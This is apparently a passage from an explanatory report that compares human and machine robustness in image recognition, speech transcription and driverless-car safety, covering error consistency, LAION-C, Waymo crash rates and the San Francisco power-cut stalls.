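Three kinds of evidence suggest that these images are out-of-distribution for models trained on LAION, the public web collection. Pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the older test, were easy to find in LAION. Models performed much worse on the new images than on ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of learned features in two collections, was about 70 between LAION and the new images, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

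A model's difficulty with distorted images is, alone, weak evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, because covering most of an object makes it hard to recognize even when the covering is familiar. Li's team trained one model on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The images therefore contained enough information to identify many of the objects, and lack of practice probably explains much of the model's earlier difficulty.

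The machines' overall lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On those, EVA-G averaged 77% and the best people 47%. On the first three, EVA-G averaged 58% and the best people 64%. A test with more mosaics and fewer stickers could have put people ahead, so the overall average is a poor measure of general robustness.

The models' success on covered objects may also depend on the background. The stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify it from whatever remains visible around it. The test photographs come from ImageNet and show objects in their usual surroundings, such as boats on water, so the background is a useful clue. LAION-C changes how the images look but keeps those surroundings, so it can't show whether these models would recognize an object somewhere unusual, such as a boat on a motorway.

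The 55.2% for the "best person" is the average of the top student scores on each distortion, which came from more than one student. Each student saw 600 images split between two distortions, so only about six people attempted any given distortion. The comparison is therefore between the best of about six people and the best of 58 models. A larger group would probably have included someone who scored higher.

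### Speech with noise and accents

Besides images, Lohn considered Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system from 2015 whose developers had also measured how well people transcribed the same recordings. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Recordings | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| News read aloud (WSJ '92) | 3.10% | 5.03% |
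| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise (CHiME) | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise (CHiME) | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn concluded that the machine's decline was gradual and "comparable in magnitude to the humans", although he granted that people were more robust. From read news to real noise, the machine's error rate rose by 18.5 points, to seven times its earlier level, while people's rose by 6.8 points, to 2.4 times theirs. The machine made 38% fewer errors than people on read news but 82% more in real noise.

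Lohn's description of people and the machine as "comparable" is fair for Indian accents, where they performed almost equally, but it is too generous to the machine for real noise. The machine may even have had an advantage, because its training data might have included similar accents and noise, as Lohn notes. His more modest claim that neither people's nor the machine's performance collapsed is well supported. The recordings also differ in vocabulary and speaking style, so noise isn't the only cause of the rise in errors.

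These figures are a poor guide to current systems. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its developers reported that it approached human accuracy and robustness on standard tests without further training on them. As with images, broader training data seems to have narrowed the gap, and later systems have probably narrowed it further.

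### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced a measure of this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It compares how often two observers are right or wrong together with how often this would happen if their mistakes were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

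Suppose each observer is right on 90% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are in fact right or wrong together on 88% of images, then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. For 100 images, the possibilities include:

| Mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | κ |
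|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same image | 80 | 20 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly shared | 84 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Identical | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Simple agreement is misleading because two observers who never fail on the same image still agree on 80 of the 100. The "both wrong" column matters most when one observer checks the other's work, since a checker who makes the same mistakes won't catch them.

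On the 17 sets of altered images from 2021, pairs of people had a κ of about 0.39, according to Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. The models had lower values, and the most accurate one had almost the lowest of those shown here:

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
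| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student is nearly twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its mistakes are not noticeably more like people's. Small differences in this column mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for these models and found that each overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

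Networks shared far more mistakes with each other. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design, had a κ of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different versions of ImageNet, one repainted in artistic styles, had a κ of 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. A second network is therefore a poor check on the first. If two observers are each 90% accurate, both are wrong on about 7.7% of images at a κ of 0.74, but on 2.8% at a κ of 0.2. A person with the same accuracy would probably catch more of the first network's mistakes.

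The training method can also affect how closely a network's mistakes resemble people's. Chang Ortega's team trained 11 versions of one network, changing only the balance between learning to name images and learning what images look like. The versions with the most humanlike mistakes used a mixture of both.

κ is bound to be low when one observer is far more accurate than the other, so a low κ doesn't always mean that a model recognizes objects in an unusual way. In LAION-C, κ between models and people never rose much above 0.4, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. On the luminance checkerboard, though, EVA-G was right on 97.2% of images and the average person on 53.1%, so κ would have been only about 0.06 even if people had also missed every image that EVA-G missed. LAION-C also has no figure for how much people agree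 with each other, because no two students saw the same image.

### Difficulty for people as the scale

People have no training dataset, so the term "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to define it for people by how much a distortion lowers their accuracy. First, they convert each accuracy to a logit, the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. Then they compute

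OOD score = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on clean images) / standard deviation of the logits on clean images

Suppose people are right on 95% of clean images, a logit of 2.94, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A light blur that reduces accuracy to 80%, a logit of 1.39, scores −3.1. Noise that reduces it to 50%, a logit of 0, scores −5.9. Both distortions are now on one scale, even though pixels of blur can't be converted directly into an amount of noise.

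Xu's team applied the score to the 2021 human data and used a clustering method to sort the conditions into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People were guessing in the extreme-OOD group. Averages that include such conditions can make a model look unlike people when the images contain no usable information for them to agree on.

Separating the groups changed which models made the most human-like mistakes. In the near group, older convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate. In the far group, the order reversed. Models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, ranked high in both. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. People's mistakes were also more closely related to how difficult an image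 was than to the type of distortion. When images were moderately hard, people tended to fail on the same ones and often gave the same wrong answer. When images were very hard, their mistakes varied more from person to person.

The scale makes Lohn's rough levels easier to apply, because testers can assign a condition to a level by measuring people instead of arguing about distances. But a tiny adversarial change, or a new hospital's slightly different tissue stain, may not affect people at all. Both would then count as reference conditions, although either could ruin a model's accuracy. This is a serious gap, because testers can use the scale to compare mistakes but not to find where a model is likely to be brittle. The scores also come from only four people in each condition, who saw each image for a fifth of a second.

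### Conditions for a fair comparison

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A person who fails to name a dog in a blurred image may be unable to recognize it, or may have had too little time, misunderstood the task or stopped trying. A model can likewise fail because the answers it is allowed to give don't fit what it has learned. Firestone recommends placing similar limits on people and models, or adapting the task to each, before concluding that one lacks an ability.

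The 2021 study and LAION-C made different choices:

| | Study of 2021 | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds, then a noise pattern | 2.5 seconds |
| Practice | 320 undistorted images, with feedback | 90 images, half of them with other distortions |
| Bonus | Up to €15, rising with accuracy | $0.50 for each block above a threshold |
| People per distortion | 4 to 10 | About 6 |

Viewing time makes the largest difference to what the result means. The networks in the 2021 study process an image in one pass, while the brain can send signals back to earlier stages and process the image again. Showing people the image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, reduces this advantage. That is appropriate for studying how the two kinds of vision differ, but not for deciding whether a camera can replace a person who has several seconds to study a screen. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge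 that people might have scored higher with more time. LAION-C allows 2.5 seconds, which removes most of that objection but still rules out long inspection or a second attempt.

The models also had far more relevant training. Many were trained on over a million labelled ImageNet photographs, from the same source as the clean versions of the test images. The students knew the objects from everyday life but had only 90 practice images. People might improve considerably after a few hours with mosaics, as the retrained model did.

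Pay may have been a weak incentive in LAION-C. The paper gives the bonus threshold as 90% accuracy, based on earlier results. If that means 90% of the images in a block, a typical student, who got 47% right, had little chance of earning the bonus. The 2021 study started paying a bonus at 15% below the previous average, so even a slightly below-average participant had a reason to try harder.

How expert people are at classifying images depends on the categories. ImageNet has 1,000, including more than a hundred dog breeds that most people can't name, so these experiments use 16 broad ones. That makes the test fair to ordinary viewers but leaves out the fine distinctions that make up much of the networks' training. A network that reads medical scans should be compared with radiologists rather than students.

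The comparison also depends on whether the standard is the average person or the best one. On LAION-C, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1%, above the average person's 47.0% but slightly below the best people's 55.2%. An employer replacing typical workers would use the average score as the standard, while one replacing a hand-picked specialist would use the best.

Finally, the choice of test images can decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution, step by step, until most people could no longer identify the object. The "recognition gap" is the drop in recognition from one version to the next, so a fall from 90% to 20% is a gap of 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for algorithms, and Ullman's team concluded that human vision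 uses features that the algorithms lacked. But they had picked the images at the step where people's recognition collapsed. When other researchers picked images at the point where a network's recognition collapsed, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one.

### Adversarial images shown to people

People seem immune to adversarial images mainly because the changes are hard to see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such images could also mislead people. They designed changes that fooled many different networks at once, then showed people the images for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the attack's intended wrong answer more often than they otherwise would. Turning the pattern of changes upside down removed the effect, so the changes did more than make the image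 harder to see.

In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that adversarial changes to images influenced people's judgements even without a time limit. They showed people two versions of a photograph, each altered towards a different class, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

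The effect on people is small. They show a slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, whereas networks label a clear photograph of a vase as a cat. Still, the effect suggests that some adversarial changes contain faint traces of the target class that people can also detect.

Making networks resistant to such changes brings their mistakes somewhat closer to people's but doesn't make them robust in general. Geirhos and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. κ with people was 0.178 for the version with no adversarial training and 0.240 for the version with the strongest, while accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. Rotating an image by 90 degrees lowered the accuracy of these networks by 50%.

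None of these experiments finds the worst case for a person. Attackers can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer but not a person's, so they have to design the changes on networks and hope that people respond in the same way. As with any attack, the results give only an upper bound on robustness, and that bound is probably much looser for people than for machines.

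## Driving: human and machine crash rates

Experiments with photographs and recordings compare people and machines on single judgements. Driving allows a fuller comparison because people and driverless cars do the whole job on the same streets. Both drive enough miles for crashes to accumulate. Police record many of the crashes involving human drivers, and a federal order requires companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Measuring crashes per mile also avoids guessing how many decisions a driver makes.

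NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first three months of 2026 at 0.99.

### The miles needed to compare deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, at 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The human rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule,

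miles without a death = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough to release.

Waymo has since driven almost that far, mostly by running a public service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This doesn't settle the question, because the calculation requires miles without any deaths, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

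Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to December 2024. In the same urban areas, excluding freeways, human drivers had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of having none, so Waymo's record is limited evidence that its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

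### Two comparisons of less severe crashes

Nonfatal crashes are common enough to compare between humans and machines, but uneven reporting makes the comparison difficult. Self-driving car companies have had to report even light scrapes, while human drivers often don't report crashes that injure someone.

In a preprint paid for by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the companies' crash reports and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They judged that 78% of the 736 crashes would have gone unreported. They then compared Waymo's remaining driverless crashes with police records from the same urban areas and years, again excluding freeways.

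Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers covers five cities. The human benchmark uses police records for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human injury rate by about 47%. It does not correct for underreporting of airbag or serious-injury crashes. Waymo researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, using data from 56.7 million miles, and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

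In this table, the 50-million-mile rows come from Teoh and colleagues, and the 271-million-mile rows come from Waymo. The counts and intervals in Waymo's rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences, treating the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
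| Injury | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 271 million | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The two injury reductions are almost identical, but the human crash rates used for San Francisco are very different. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes is about the right size to explain the smaller differences in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it is too small to explain a fivefold one. Geography probably accounts for much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. The two comparisons also give different injury rates for Waymo's cars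 in the city, 0.31 and 0.67. Even the least favourable combination, 0.67 against 1.27, puts Waymo 47% below the human rate. The evidence that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of reduction.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since a robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every US operator, Jang (2026) looked at crashes that involved at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. When the robotaxi had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. They can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

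The benefit varies with the type of crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human rate, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front. The cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the difference could be due to chance.

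Some other outcomes have too few events for a conclusion. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with 13 expected at the human rate. Teoh and colleagues counted only 3 crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, although Waymo's larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected. Teoh and colleagues also had only 2 crashes from Austin.

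Both comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and neither applies to other operators, most of which publish little or none. The cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and in cities with little snow. Those limits may prevent crashes, and the results are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive without them.

### The San Francisco power cut

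On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark over a large area, and the outage also knocked out cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many asked for confirmation that requests backed up and some answers came late.

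City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some cars may have stopped more than once, so the number of cars may be lower. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

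A backlog like this can form even if every car works as designed. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour, or about 17 a minute in total, and the remote staff can answer 50 a minute. If a power cut makes each car send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and the queue initially grows by 50 a minute. A test of one car at one dark intersection would not reveal the problem, because the staff would answer its request immediately.

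Crash statistics record little of what happens when a robotaxi stops and blocks the road. They include a collision if another vehicle hits the stationary robotaxi, but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind it.

During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. The update may not help in a different emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

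### School buses and floods

As in the power cut, Waymo's cars shared a weakness around school buses. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Stopped school buses are a common sight, but they come under a special rule that often requires traffic in both directions to stop. The Austin school district reported that violations continued after Waymo's first attempt to fix the software.

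Waymo issued the 2026 recall of 3,791 cars described earlier, and at one point suspended its service in Atlanta, because of floods, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Probably few of the recalled cars had driven into deep water, but the recall covered them all because they ran the same software and any of them might have done so on a flooded road.

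### When many cars fail together

Suppose a city has 3,650 robotaxis and each one blocks a street once a year. If they fail independently, about ten cars block streets on a typical day, and the chance of more than 30 doing so on a given day is less than one in ten million. If a shared fault makes them all fail on the same day, 3,650 cars block streets that day and none do for the rest of the year. The city could easily tow ten cars a day, but the shared fault would leave it with far more than it could tow in an afternoon, even though the yearly total and the rate per mile are the same in both cases.

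Recovery is also harder. During the San Francisco outage, some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. Stanford CIS points out that this may be difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Human drivers can also fail together, for instance when there is unexpected fog or ice on a motorway. But they differ in experience and caution, and they don't all rely on the same remote office for help.

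When cars run identical software, one repair can reach them all, while nobody can update millions of human drivers. But a faulty update can spread just as widely, and a single crash can cast doubt on every car running the software. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise withdrew its whole driverless fleet that month.

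Shared faults also limit what we can conclude from high mileage. The intervals in the table assume that crashes occur independently, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions on different streets. For citywide power cuts, the relevant number of trials is the number of power cuts, not miles, and a fleet can encounter only a handful in 271 million miles.

### Which driver to compare with

Both crash comparisons use the average driver, which is the right benchmark for estimating how total crashes would change if robotaxis took over a typical sample of today's driving.

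A sober, attentive driver is a higher standard than an average driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, so there is no crash rate to compare with Waymo's. To match Waymo in the data of Teoh and colleagues, sober, attentive drivers would need to have 32% as many police-reportable crashes per mile as average drivers and 19% as many injury crashes, but neither comparison shows whether they do.

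Newer cars also help human drivers, but modern safety equipment explains little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

A robotaxi often replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver. Waymo says no public data provide crash and mileage figures for these drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Cheaper robotaxis might also attract people who would otherwise have driven home drunk, and replacing those drivers would prevent more crashes than replacing professionals.

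Other trips might replace a bus ride or a walk, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. With an injury-crash rate 18% of the human rate, robotaxis would increase injury crashes only if they drove more than about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

These benchmarks suit different decisions. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare their injury rate with that of the trips they replace. A regulator investigating a single failure, such as a car that passes a stopped school bus, should compare the car with an attentive driver, because the law expects people to pay attention. For the power cut, the fairest benchmark would be how human drivers handled the same dark intersections on the same day, but crash records don't show this.
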